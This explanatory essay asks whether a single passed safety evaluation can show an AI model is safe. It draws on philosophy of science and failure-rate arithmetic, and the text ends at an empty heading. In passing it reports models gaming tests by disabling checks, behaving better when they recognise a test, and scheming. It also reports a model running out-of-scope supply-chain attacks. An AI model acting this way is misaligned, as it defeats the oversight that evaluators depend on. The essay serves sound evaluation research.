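# Whether One Passed Test Can Establish That an AI Model Is Safe

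## What it means for a model to pass a safety test

A safety evaluation, or safety test, runs an AI model on chosen inputs under chosen conditions and scores the result. In an invented example, a company wants to sort its invoices with an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools for reading and changing files. The company instructs the agent to work only inside a folder named Invoices. A tester runs the agent once on a practice computer. The agent renames forty files, every file outside the folder is the same after the run as before, and the tester records a pass.

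In one run, on one set of files, the tester saw the agent leave the rest of the machine alone. The company wants to know more broadly whether the agent stays within its permitted scope. A claim that it does is a safety property, meaning a claim about what a model does or cannot do over a stated range of inputs and conditions. The tester has to infer the property from the run, and that inference can fail in several places.

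Real tests score agents in much the same way. *OSGuard* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, for agents that operate a computer. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes its task and the machine then passes a set of checks, such as whether protected files are unchanged and no copies have appeared outside the permitted area. In one task, the agent has to clear YouTube entries from a browsing history but keep other entries that the testers have mixed in. Requiring the agent to finish matters because an agent that did nothing would leave every file safe.

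The judge is whatever labels a result as safe or unsafe. In *OSGuard* it is a list of fixed rules. In other tests it is a person or, where answers are free text, a second language model with a marking scheme. Judges make mistakes, and *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to check a model judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

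### A language model as an object of testing

A language model takes in a text prompt and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software then picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks a fragment other than the most likely one. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any word, and if the model is acting as an agent, a different word may result in a different command. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment. This removes most of the variation, but the International Network notes that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider's machines process requests in batches.

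The probabilities depend on the entire input. This includes the user's request, the system prompt (standing instructions that the deploying company places before the request) and, for an agent, the text of every file it has opened and every error message it has received. For this reason, Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a literature review of evaluation methods, distinguish the AI model from the AI system. The model is the trained network. The system also includes the system prompt, any databases and the scaffolding, which is the surrounding program that carries out the model's commands. Every test runs a particular system, so if the company later rewrites its system prompt, the pass applies to a system it no longer uses.

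No one writes a model's behaviour down as a program. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs resemble the examples and earn good ratings, and an engineer cannot open the result and read off the rules it follows. Grey and Segerie retell an example involving the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A programmer who implements it writes one formula for all shifts, so a correct answer at a shift of 3 is good evidence about a shift of 67. OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve the cipher at shifts of 3 and 5, which are common in online examples, but tended to fail completely at 67. Later models may well have no trouble with the puzzle, as Grey and Segerie expected, but the difficulty for testers remains. Success on one input supports a prediction about another only if the same mechanism handles both, and with a trained network the tester usually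 does not know whether it does.

### Claims that one run can settle

How much a single run establishes depends on the logical form of the claim, which can be existential ("the model can do X"), universal ("the model never does X"), or statistical ("the model does X in fewer than one case in N").

Suppose the invoice agent had deleted a file in a neighbouring folder. That one run would prove that the agent can act outside its folder and refute the claim that it never does. The clean run proves only that the agent can stay inside its folder while sorting invoices, which nobody doubted. It doesn't prove that the agent never acts outside its folder, because that claim covers every run anyone might start, and one clean run doesn't show how the others would go unless something else connects them.

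*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in terms of abilities. A success conclusively shows that a model has an ability, while a failure to bring the ability out is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. Even the success is conclusive only under the background assumption that the model really did the task. The International Network warns that models may score by finding a solution file left in the test environment or by disabling the check that would have failed them.

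A statistical claim concerns the failure rate, which is the probability that one trial (an independent run of the procedure) shows the unwanted behaviour under stated conditions. One clean trial gives little evidence about this rate, since an agent that shows the behaviour in half of all trials will still pass the first one half the time. One failure does not strictly refute a claim of "fewer than one in a thousand", but it should make anyone who believed the claim doubt it, because a rate that low would produce a failure on the first trial less than one time in a thousand. The claim also means little unless it specifies which trials it covers, because the rate over repeats of one invoice job may be very different from the rate over a thousand different jobs or a thousand attempts by a determined intruder.

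### Tests of ability, of tendency and of safeguards

In a test of ability, evaluators ask whether the model can do something dangerous, such as exploit a flaw in someone's software. The model passes if it fails to do so, which means that how much a pass shows depends on how hard the evaluators tried to make it succeed. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model has but does not show by default, through better wording, better tools, more attempts or further training. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then put the same model into a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A team that had stopped at the first result would have greatly underestimated the model because of the scaffold it used.

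Researchers disagree about whether tests of dangerous abilities give upper bounds on risk. Grey and Segerie say they do, but concede in the same review that tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests give upper bounds, because no principled method shows when elicitation has brought out a model's full ability. They seem to be right as a matter of logic, since a bound from testing holds only for a stated amount of effort, and someone else may always try harder.

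A test of tendency (the literature mostly says "propensity") looks at what a model does by default when it has several options. Pushing the agent as hard as possible towards other folders would defeat the purpose of the folder test, which is a test of this kind, because the company wants to know how the agent behaves in ordinary work. A pass means that the unwanted behaviour did not appear in the situations tested, but it does not show why. Training may have produced a stable disposition to respect such limits, or the agent may have failed to find a way into any other folder. Grey and Segerie make a similar point about truthfulness, noting that a model's answers can become more truthful because it knows more, with no change in its honesty. The difference matters to the company because restraint that results from incompetence may vanish when the company switches to a stronger model.

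Safeguards keep users from getting at a model's harmful abilities or keep the model's actions within limits. They include refusals learned in training, filters, access permissions, and monitoring software. People or programs test safeguards by trying to defeat them. For the invoice agent, a tester might plant a file containing an instruction to copy the folder's contents elsewhere. A pass means that these attackers did not get through with the skill and time they had. Grey and Segerie also describe control evaluations, in which testers treat the model itself as the attacker.

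Confusing these kinds of test produces false reassurance. If evaluators ask for dangerous knowledge and the model refuses, they have seen a safeguard work but have not learned whether the model has the knowledge. This is one reason the International Network advises recording whether safeguards were on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that separates the two, with "maximal capability evaluations" first and a "safeguards evaluation" afterward. The assessment found that the framework gave no detail on how the safeguards evaluation works and no criterion for sufficient protection, so a reader who learned that a model had passed would not know what the test involved or how much protection it required.

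### Three gaps between the test and the claim

Even if every check on the clean invoice run was sound, the run does not establish that the agent stays in its folder, because the same agent might by chance stray tomorrow on the same files. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this kind of variation for refusals. It put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draw). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs, moving between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did. For one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

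Those figures need some care because the models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have, and because part of the variation comes from the judge. The variation also differed greatly by subject. Results for requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while those for requests about self-harm hardly varied, so a single run probably misleads most where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear. The general finding extends beyond refusals. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt* (2026) cites studies of consistency under repeated prompts in medicine, education and professional testing, and concludes that outputs vary even when the prompt, model and settings stay the same.

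Repeating the invoice run ten thousand times would deal with chance fairly well, but it would not test any new inputs, because every run would use the same forty files. None would contain a shortcut that leads out of the folder, an invoice that refers to a contract in another folder, or instructions in Portuguese. Grey and Segerie call the space of possible situations effectively infinite, so that even millions of examples amount to roughly 0% of it. The possible sums on a pocket calculator are endless too, but people trust it after trying a few because they know how it works. The size of the space becomes a problem when the tester also doesn't know where in it the behaviour changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, accordingly treats the worst behaviour that an assessment finds as typically only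 a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

Test conditions also differ from real use. The practice computer has no real passwords, no years of clutter and no colleagues moving files during a job. Even smaller differences can matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that evaluators cannot tell from results in one format how large the difference will be. For the gravest risks, evaluators cannot try to reproduce real use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a test for biological risk does not involve carrying out an attack, so evaluators measure stand-ins, such as whether the model supplies relevant information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that chemical and biological evaluations generally examine one tool at a time, whereas real work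 might combine several, and that it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

Whether a safety claim holds can depend on the direction of the test's error. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A test finds covert misbehaviour in 5% of runs, and the safety claim is that the rate in use is at most 10%. If test conditions suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false although the test seemed to support it. A model that recognises tests could produce such a gap, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. The existential claim that the model sometimes misbehaves still holds, because it did so under the conditions observed. A claim about how often it misbehaves becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below a threshold can be false.

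Developers can narrow this gap by simulating deployment before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that tool use remains the hardest case to simulate, because a faithful rerun may require rebuilding files and services that change as the agent acts on them. This difficulty applies to the invoice agent, which uses tools.

### Whether a single evaluation can be enough

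On one view, a well-designed evaluation can settle a safety claim because other knowledge already covers what the test does not. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model could not cause serious harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. In the paper's deliberately trivial example, anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. For serious cases, the paper proposes a graph of the abilities that a harmful outcome would require, with tasks to measure them. If the outcome requires all of several abilities and the model plainly lacks one, a good test of that ability can be enough to support the argument. When the paper appeared, developers' safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a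 system is acceptably safe for a stated use) had relied mainly on this kind of inability.

Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of evaluations in general, but accept that testing could in principle establish whether people can misuse a current model. The evaluators would have to be better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, for example because they can retrain it and attackers cannot. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of that standard.

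Others hold that a safety claim needs systematic variation, meaning that testers must change inputs and conditions by a plan to find where a behaviour holds and where it stops. A dispute over a Google DeepMind safety case illustrates the concern. Scheming would require situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances, and the case rested partly on tests for it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), 9 of the 11 tests examined essentially the same ability, noticing that a task cannot be finished without changing a configuration file. The 11 results are therefore much weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be. The reviewers also object that the tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. They criticised the safety case's reasoning and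 did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

Since 2024, it has become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The Singapore Consensus reports that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and it judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. But Barnett and Thiergart expect that more thorough testing of the same type would still leave the upper limit of a model's abilities unknown.

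Much of the disagreement is about what connects the tested case to the untested ones. If the operating system denies the invoice agent all access outside its folder, an engineer can read the rule that does so, and one attempt to write elsewhere that ends in an error message is good evidence that the rule is in force. If the only barrier is a sentence in the system prompt, a run in which the agent stays in its folder is one sample of its behaviour. Nobody has written down the limits of that behaviour, so the tester has to look for them.

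## Philosophy of science on decisive and varied experiments

Scientists and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether one test can settle a question. In 1620, Francis Bacon thought it sometimes could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes his crucial experiment as an ideal experiment that can determine on its own which of two rival hypotheses is correct. Bacon compared it to a fingerpost, the sign at a crossroads.

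An experiment in 1648 shows the reasoning. If someone fills a long glass tube with mercury and stands it upside down in a dish, the mercury sinks only part of the way and leaves an apparently empty space at the top. One hypothesis was that nature resists empty space and this resistance holds the mercury up. Another was that the weight of the outside air pushes it up. Both predict the same result at the foot of a mountain, but only the second predicts a lower column at the summit, where there is less air overhead. Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a tube up the Puy de Dôme in central France and found that the mercury stood lower at the summit.

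In a crucial experiment, rival hypotheses predict different results, so the result favours one of them. A thousand readings at the foot of the mountain would not have helped settle the dispute, because both hypotheses predicted them.

### Duhem's two objections

The French physicist Pierre Duhem held that science has no crucial experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*. His main example in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906, English translation 1954) came from the study of light. Newton held that light consists of tiny particles. On his account, water attracts the particles as they reach its surface, which bends their path and speeds them up, so light should travel faster in water than in air. On the wave theory, the path bends because the waves slow down. In 1850 Léon Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau, working separately, compared the two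 speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water.

The argument against Newton has two inferences. The first is that light is not made of particles, because particles would go faster in water than in air, and light goes slower. The second is that light must therefore be waves, because it is either particles or waves. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, sets out the logic of such arguments and finds an objection from Duhem to each inference.

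The first objection concerns background assumptions, which are claims that must be true for a result to bear on the hypothesis. The hypothesis that light consists of particles does not by itself imply anything about how light behaves in water. Newton also had to assume that forces act on the particles at the surface, and the wave theorist Christiaan Huygens had to make assumptions about the fine structure of the ether, the medium in which he thought light waves travel. Changing such assumptions could reverse a prediction. Between 1637 and 1801, each of the main conceptions of light had some defenders who held that light speeds up in water and others who held that it slows down. The result of 1850 therefore showed that at least one of Newton's claims, either the particle hypothesis or an assumption he added to it, was wrong, but it did not show which.

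The second objection is that the list of rivals may be incomplete. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other, because there is no third possibility. Light might be projectiles or a vibration, but Duhem asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" In 1905, the year before Duhem's book appeared, Albert Einstein had proposed that the energy of light comes in separate packets, and the photons of modern physics match neither of the candidates of 1850.

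Both objections apply to the invoice agent's clean run, in which no files outside the folder changed. To infer that the agent respects the limit, the tester must assume that the job gave it some occasion to leave the folder, and that an agent either always respects the limit or always ignores it. If the job gave no such occasion, an agent that ignored the limit would have produced the same clean run. The second assumption leaves out an agent that respects the limit in short jobs but loses track of it in long ones, or one that respects it until an error message suggests a way around it.

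Philosophers usually discuss the first objection using failed predictions, which a scientist can blame on the apparatus to save a favourite theory. But Weber notes that a false background assumption can also hide the fact that the hypothesis being tested is false. This is more dangerous in a safety evaluation, because few people look for a fault in the apparatus after a welcome result.

### Crucial experiments that are not decisive

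Weber observes that Duhem's argument allows only deductive inference, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and that it is flawless on those terms. The argument does not settle whether one experiment can give strong but fallible support to one hypothesis over others.

Cassini (2023), in *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments*, traces the trouble to a confusion between crucial experiments and decisive ones. Every experiment depends on background knowledge that it does not test, so no experiment is decisive, but experiments can still have value as evidence. *Crucial Experiments*, an article of March 2026, draws the same distinction and uses it to define a crucial experiment as one that tests two or more rivals and, if it succeeds, confirms one and refutes the others. It need not refute every possible rival.

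The 1850 experiments meet this weaker standard. Cassini (2015) argues against Duhem's reading of them and adds that scientists can describe the results in terms that are neutral between the theories. A follower of Newton and a follower of Huygens could both accept that light had taken longer to cross the water. A result can therefore outlast the theories it was meant to test. Cassini discusses an 1851 experiment in which Fizeau sent light through moving water. Fizeau took the result to support a theory of how moving matter drags the ether along. Einstein later counted it in favour of special relativity, which did not exist at the time of the experiment.

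In a safety test, the neutral result is the log of what happened, including the commands the agent issued and the files that changed. Because "passed" is an interpretation of that log, evaluators who keep the log can reinterpret an old pass if they later learn, for example, that the judge overlooked files the agent had copied and then deleted.

The distinction preserves a role for crucial experiments, though a weaker one than Bacon gave them. On Cassini's account, a crucial experiment may not give sufficient reason to accept or reject a theory. But a company about to deploy a model has to accept or reject a claim. Passing a well-designed test can be good evidence for the claim that the invoice agent respects its limit over one named alternative, but the company still needs a separate argument that no other alternative matters.

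### The Meselson-Stahl experiment

Some experiments seem to have settled a question nearly by themselves. Weber examines one from 1957, which biologists have called the most beautiful experiment in biology. James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed in 1953 that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other. They suggested that a cell copies it by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. Max Delbrück objected that the strands would be too hard to untangle, and by the mid-1950s there were two other proposals. One was that the old double strand stays whole and the copy is entirely new, and the other was that every molecule contains a mix of old and new fragments.

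Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, which the bacteria built into their DNA. They then moved the bacteria to ordinary, lighter nitrogen and took samples as the bacteria multiplied. To compare the DNA's density across samples, they spun it for many hours in a salt solution that becomes denser toward the bottom of the tube. DNA collects in a band where the solution matches its density. The three hypotheses predict different bands.

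| Hypothesis | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each molecule has one old strand and one new (semi-conservative) | One band of intermediate density | An intermediate band and a light band |
| The old molecule stays whole (conservative) | A heavy band and a light band | A heavy band and a light band |
| Old and new fragments are mixed (dispersive) | One band of intermediate density | One band, closer to light |

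Meselson and Stahl saw the first pattern, and almost everyone accepted that Watson and Crick had been right. But the conservative hypothesis could also explain the intermediate band if whole heavy molecules had stuck end to end to whole light ones. Meselson and Stahl could not exclude this in 1957. The needles they used to load the samples had also broken the DNA into much shorter pieces than they supposed. By luck, their mistake about the length made no difference, because the method separates molecules by density. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves and found that its density stayed the same, which counted against the end-to-end explanation.

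Weber argues that the experiment was strong evidence even before Rolfe's work, by inference to the best explanation. Someone who finds a print in the exact shape of a bear's paw infers a bear, although a prankster could have made it. Similarly, the semi-conservative hypothesis, together with a description of the laboratory procedure, was enough to explain the bands. The conservative hypothesis needed an extra process that glued molecules together, and gave no reason to expect one. On this view, scientists do not have to verify every background assumption beforehand. They may infer the hypothesis and some of its assumptions together, because the combination explains the data and the alternatives do not.

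The reply to the second objection relies on background knowledge. Weber disagrees with the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, who had suggested that the three hypotheses cover every possibility because a new molecule must contain all, some or none of an original strand. He gives a fourth possibility, in which the cell destroys the old molecule and makes two new ones. But chemistry and the need to preserve the sequence of DNA's building blocks ruled out most imaginable schemes. Of the proposals that met these constraints, only Watson and Crick's explained the bands without additions.

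Weber's defence is persuasive for DNA, and it shows what a single safety test would need to have similar force. The biologists knew a lot about what could and could not happen inside the cell. Evaluators seldom know this much about a trained network, so they have much less reason to think they have listed the serious alternatives. A clean run also often has several equally good explanations. The invoice agent may respect the limit, may have had no reason to leave its folder, or may have found no way out. The tester could tell these apart by placing a missing invoice in an unlocked neighbouring folder and leaving its location in plain view. If the agent then stays in its own folder and reports the invoice missing, only the first explanation would lead us to expect that.

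### Severe tests

The change to the invoice test makes it more severe, in a sense the philosopher Deborah Mayo introduced in 1996. On Weber's account of Mayo's view, data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the procedure would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. A pass therefore supports a safety claim only if the model would probably have failed the test if the claim were false. The original invoice run is a weak test by this standard, because an agent willing to leave its folder would very likely have passed it too. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the claim is true divided by the probability of a pass if it is false.

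Weber rejects severity as an account of the Meselson-Stahl experiment for two reasons. First, outside formal statistics, it is hard to justify the judgment that a false hypothesis would probably have failed the test, except by saying that its success would be a strange coincidence. Second, no experiment could fully satisfy the demand for severity, because each would leave room for another alternative explanation. After Rolfe's experiment, for example, a determined critic could still suppose that chemical bonds too strong for sound waves to break had held the molecules together.

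These are good objections to severity as a complete theory of evidence, but weaker objections to severity as a requirement for safety tests. Evaluators can sometimes measure how severe a test is by running it on a model known to have the flaw it is meant to detect and counting how often that model fails. They also have more reason than the biologists to wait for further checks. Meselson and Stahl were privately convinced that Watson and Crick were right, but in print they claimed only to have shown how the old nitrogen was distributed. Weber suggests that scientists accept less risk of error in print than in deciding what to work on next. A developer that releases a model because of a mistaken pass exposes other people to the consequences, which is a reason to follow the stricter standard Meselson and Stahl used in print.

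### Experiments without a hypothesis to test

A severe test needs a definite claim and some idea of how the claim might be false. In new fields, researchers often have neither. In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) used the term "exploratory experimentation" for work that is not driven by a specific theory, typically done when researchers lack even suitable concepts.

Steinle's best-known case begins in July 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current affects a compass needle. Other researchers repeated the effect easily but could hardly describe it. Physicists were used to thinking in terms of attraction and repulsion, and the needle's movement seemed to be neither. According to *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to his book on the episode, a description of a battery, a wire and a needle often took half a page, because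 authors had to give the position of each part by compass direction. Each description covered only one arrangement and gave no general rule.

André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris, began work on the problem in September 1820. Steinle concludes from previously unknown manuscripts that Ampère had no clear research programme in the first three weeks and formed his main concepts during that time, while exploring, whereas historians had generally presented him as a man with a theory to prove. Ampère's work that year produced a rule for which way the needle turns, which replaced a long list of separate arrangements. If a person imagines lying along the wire, facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head, the needle's north pole turns to the left.

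Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four characteristics in Steinle's descriptions of exploratory experiments. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for regularities of the form "if this, then that", revises concepts that do not fit, and tries to reduce the setup to only what the effect requires. Elliott applies the idea to safety tests of nanoparticles, particles less than about 100 nanometres across that manufacturers put in products such as sunscreen. Toxicologists had usually found that harm rises with the mass of the dose, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles could do the same or greater harm if its total surface area was larger. Nobody knew which properties mattered, so a working group could not choose one decisive test. In 2005 it proposed to measure more than a dozen properties, including size, shape, surface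 charge and how the material had been stored, and to test the particles on many tissues and several animal species.

Evaluators of AI agents are often in a similar position. They may not know whether the length of a job, the wording of an instruction or an unexpected error message affects whether an agent keeps within its limits. They may also not have fully defined their concepts. For example, someone testing the invoice agent has to decide whether reading a file in another folder counts as leaving the permitted folder, and may not think of this until an agent does it.

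Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, describe exploration as the planned and thorough mapping of an unknown space. They note that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment. In their view, exploration may rely on theory, and researchers should state the assumptions that guide it. They criticise a usage in psychology that calls any analysis devised after seeing the data "exploratory", even if researchers report only the striking results. A tester who tries thirty conditions and reports only the ten in which the agent behaved well has not explored in Feest and Devezer's sense.

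*Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle, 2002) begins with a passage from the biologist Ludwik Fleck, who wrote that experiments in a new field are poorly defined and become well defined only once earlier experiments and decisions have narrowed the possible conclusions. Meselson and Stahl could ask a question with three possible answers because decades of chemistry had come before them. This suggests that crucial experiments and systematic variation often belong to different stages of one inquiry, and that researchers who skip the variation may ask their decisive question too early.

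### The horse that seemed to calculate

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst used both kinds of experiment on a horse named Hans, who belonged to Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin. In 1904 Hans appeared to read, count, add and recognise musical notes, mostly answering by tapping a hoof. A group that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined him and found no trickery. Stumpf told a newspaper that the group had ruled out only familiar tricks and aids, but many people took the finding as evidence of the horse's intelligence.

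In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst began with what he called a very simple test. In one condition the questioner knew the answer, and in the other nobody present did. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or an unfamiliar situation.

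| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Across all the series, Hans was right 90% to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not. This was a crucial experiment in the modest sense, and it showed that Hans could not do the tasks on his own, but not how he had succeeded so often. Pfungst had expected this limit. He wrote that a success when the questioner did not know the answer would have closed the examination, while a failure would require a further search for the signals the horse was using.

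Pfungst looked for the signals by removing one sense at a time. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. The signal was therefore visual. By watching von Osten, Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could produce correct or incorrect answers at will by making or suppressing these movements, which is much stronger evidence that the movements caused the answers than the correlation alone.

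Earlier testers had also tried blinders, which was the right condition to vary, but they reached the opposite conclusion because their blinders were too small to reliably block Hans's view. When Pfungst used small ones, he could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peered around the edge, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as tests without sight. By that count, Hans would have been right in a little over half of the tests in which he supposedly could not see, and sight would have seemed unnecessary.

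Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions the questioner spoke only inwardly, and he had an experiment to support this theory. Hans got 95% of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, and all 28 right when he left a path for it. Pfungst repeated both procedures and got correct answers whether or not the sound had a path to the horse, and even when he did not ask the question inwardly at all. Von Osten's results had matched his theory because his expectations influenced his movements. Even the test in which nobody was supposed to know the answer could go wrong. When asked to name the weekdays of various dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was present and knew those four answers.

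### When varied evidence is better than repetition

Von Osten could have recorded a thousand more correct answers from his horse Hans without making it more likely that Hans could count. Each answer would have depended on the same assumption, that the questioner gave Hans no cues. This is the usual reason for thinking that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repeated evidence does. Repeating a test makes chance a less likely explanation for the results, but it doesn't remove an error that every repetition shares. Changing the conditions can remove or reveal such an error, and if the hypothesis survives many changes, fewer other explanations remain.

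Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this reasoning has exceptions. In a simple version of their analysis, a test is either sound or useless, and the tester does not know which. A sound test passes every safe model and fails every unsafe one. A useless test passes any model at random, with probability *a* on each run. Let *r* be the probability that a test is sound. If the model is unsafe, two passes can come only from useless tests, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*a*² when the tester runs one test twice and (1 − *r*)²*a*² when the tester runs two independent tests once each. If the model is safe, the corresponding probabilities of two passes are *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*² and (*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*)².

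Passing the same test twice can be stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing two different tests. Two separate tests are less likely to both be useless, but repeating one test gives information about whether it is sound. Suppose that each test has a 20% chance of being sound (*r* = 0.2), that a useless test gives a pass 20% of the time whether or not the model is safe (*a* = 0.2), and that the model is as likely to be safe as not before testing. Two passes from the same test raise the probability that the model is safe to 88%, while one pass from each of two tests raises it only to 84%. Two passes in a row suggest that the test is sound, because a useless test would rarely give them. In general, repetition gives more support when (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is greater than one half.

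This exception probably matters little for passes in safety testing. A defective safety test usually passes too many models, because the elicitation was weak or the judge lenient. When *a* is above one half, (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is always below one half, so two independent tests give more support than one test repeated. If *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.9, for example, passing the same test twice raises the probability of safety from 50% to 86%, while passing two independent tests raises it to 97%. Repetition is weaker still in practice, because real defects tend to persist from run to run, whereas the probability model assumes random verdicts.

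The advantage depends on the tests being independent. Bovens and Hartmann assume in their calculation that one test being useless doesn't change the probability that the other is. Tests may share a defect if they use the same judge or are built on the same kind of task, as most of those in the Google DeepMind safety case are.

### "The model passed, so it is safe" as an argument

The argument from a pass starts with the observation that the judge recorded no unwanted behaviour in the trials. It concludes that the model has a safety property: it does not show this behaviour over a stated range of uses. This inference requires at least five background assumptions.

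1. **The elicitation was strong enough.** If the model had the ability or tendency in question, the prompts, tools, situations and number of attempts would probably have brought it out.
2. **The judge was right.** Whoever or whatever labelled the responses would have recognised the unwanted behaviour and did not mark it as safe.
3. **The set-up was as described.** The evaluators tested the stated version of the model with the stated system prompt, tools and safeguards, and no fault in the environment produced the result.
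4. **The inputs represent use.** The requests and circumstances in the test resemble those that the model will meet, including rare or hostile ones if the claim covers them.
5. **The model behaves alike when tested and when used.** In particular, it does not behave better because it has recognised a test.

The first three assumptions concern what happened during the test, and the last two are needed to apply the result to other occasions. Fewer assumptions are needed to interpret a failed test. If the invoice agent deletes a file outside its folder, the company needs only the second and third assumptions to conclude that the agent can delete such files.

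Evaluators can examine most of these assumptions separately, for example by comparing test inputs with records of use. Readers of a report that a model passed can do the same only if the evaluators described their procedure well enough. Pfungst met this problem with a Mr. Grabow, who reported that Hans had given many correct answers that the questioner supposedly did not know. Pfungst suspected poor precautions but could not analyse the tests, because Grabow had not described the conditions in enough detail.

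Each check has its own assumptions, so evaluators must eventually rely on claims they have not tested. How much they should check depends on how plausible the remaining doubts are and how much harm a mistake would do. Even if all five assumptions hold, a small number of trials can miss a rare failure by chance. The list of assumptions may also be incomplete, because nobody can prove that an unsafe model has no other way to pass. Duhem made the same argument about theories of light.

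## What a run of failure-free trials proves mathematically

Even if all five background assumptions hold, an unsafe model can pass by luck. Evaluators can calculate the probability of this from the failure rate and the number of trials.

If the failure rate is *p*, one trial is failure-free with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities for the next, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that *n* trials are all failure-free is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

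Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, illustrate this for a small test. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people build into their own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave the models a simulated security test and switched off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

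If the first two percentages are the true failure rates, the chance of seeing no failures falls as follows. The last column adds a much rarer behaviour for comparison.

| Number of runs | All clean, Astra (29.2%) | All clean, Sol (6.3%) | All clean at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 18% | 72% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 56% | 99.1% |
| 47 | under 0.001% | 4.7% | 95.4% |

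More than one in six testers who ran Astra five times would see no attack. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs enough runs to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 or below, which takes 9 runs for Astra and 47 for Sol. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs requires 2,995.

### The rule of three

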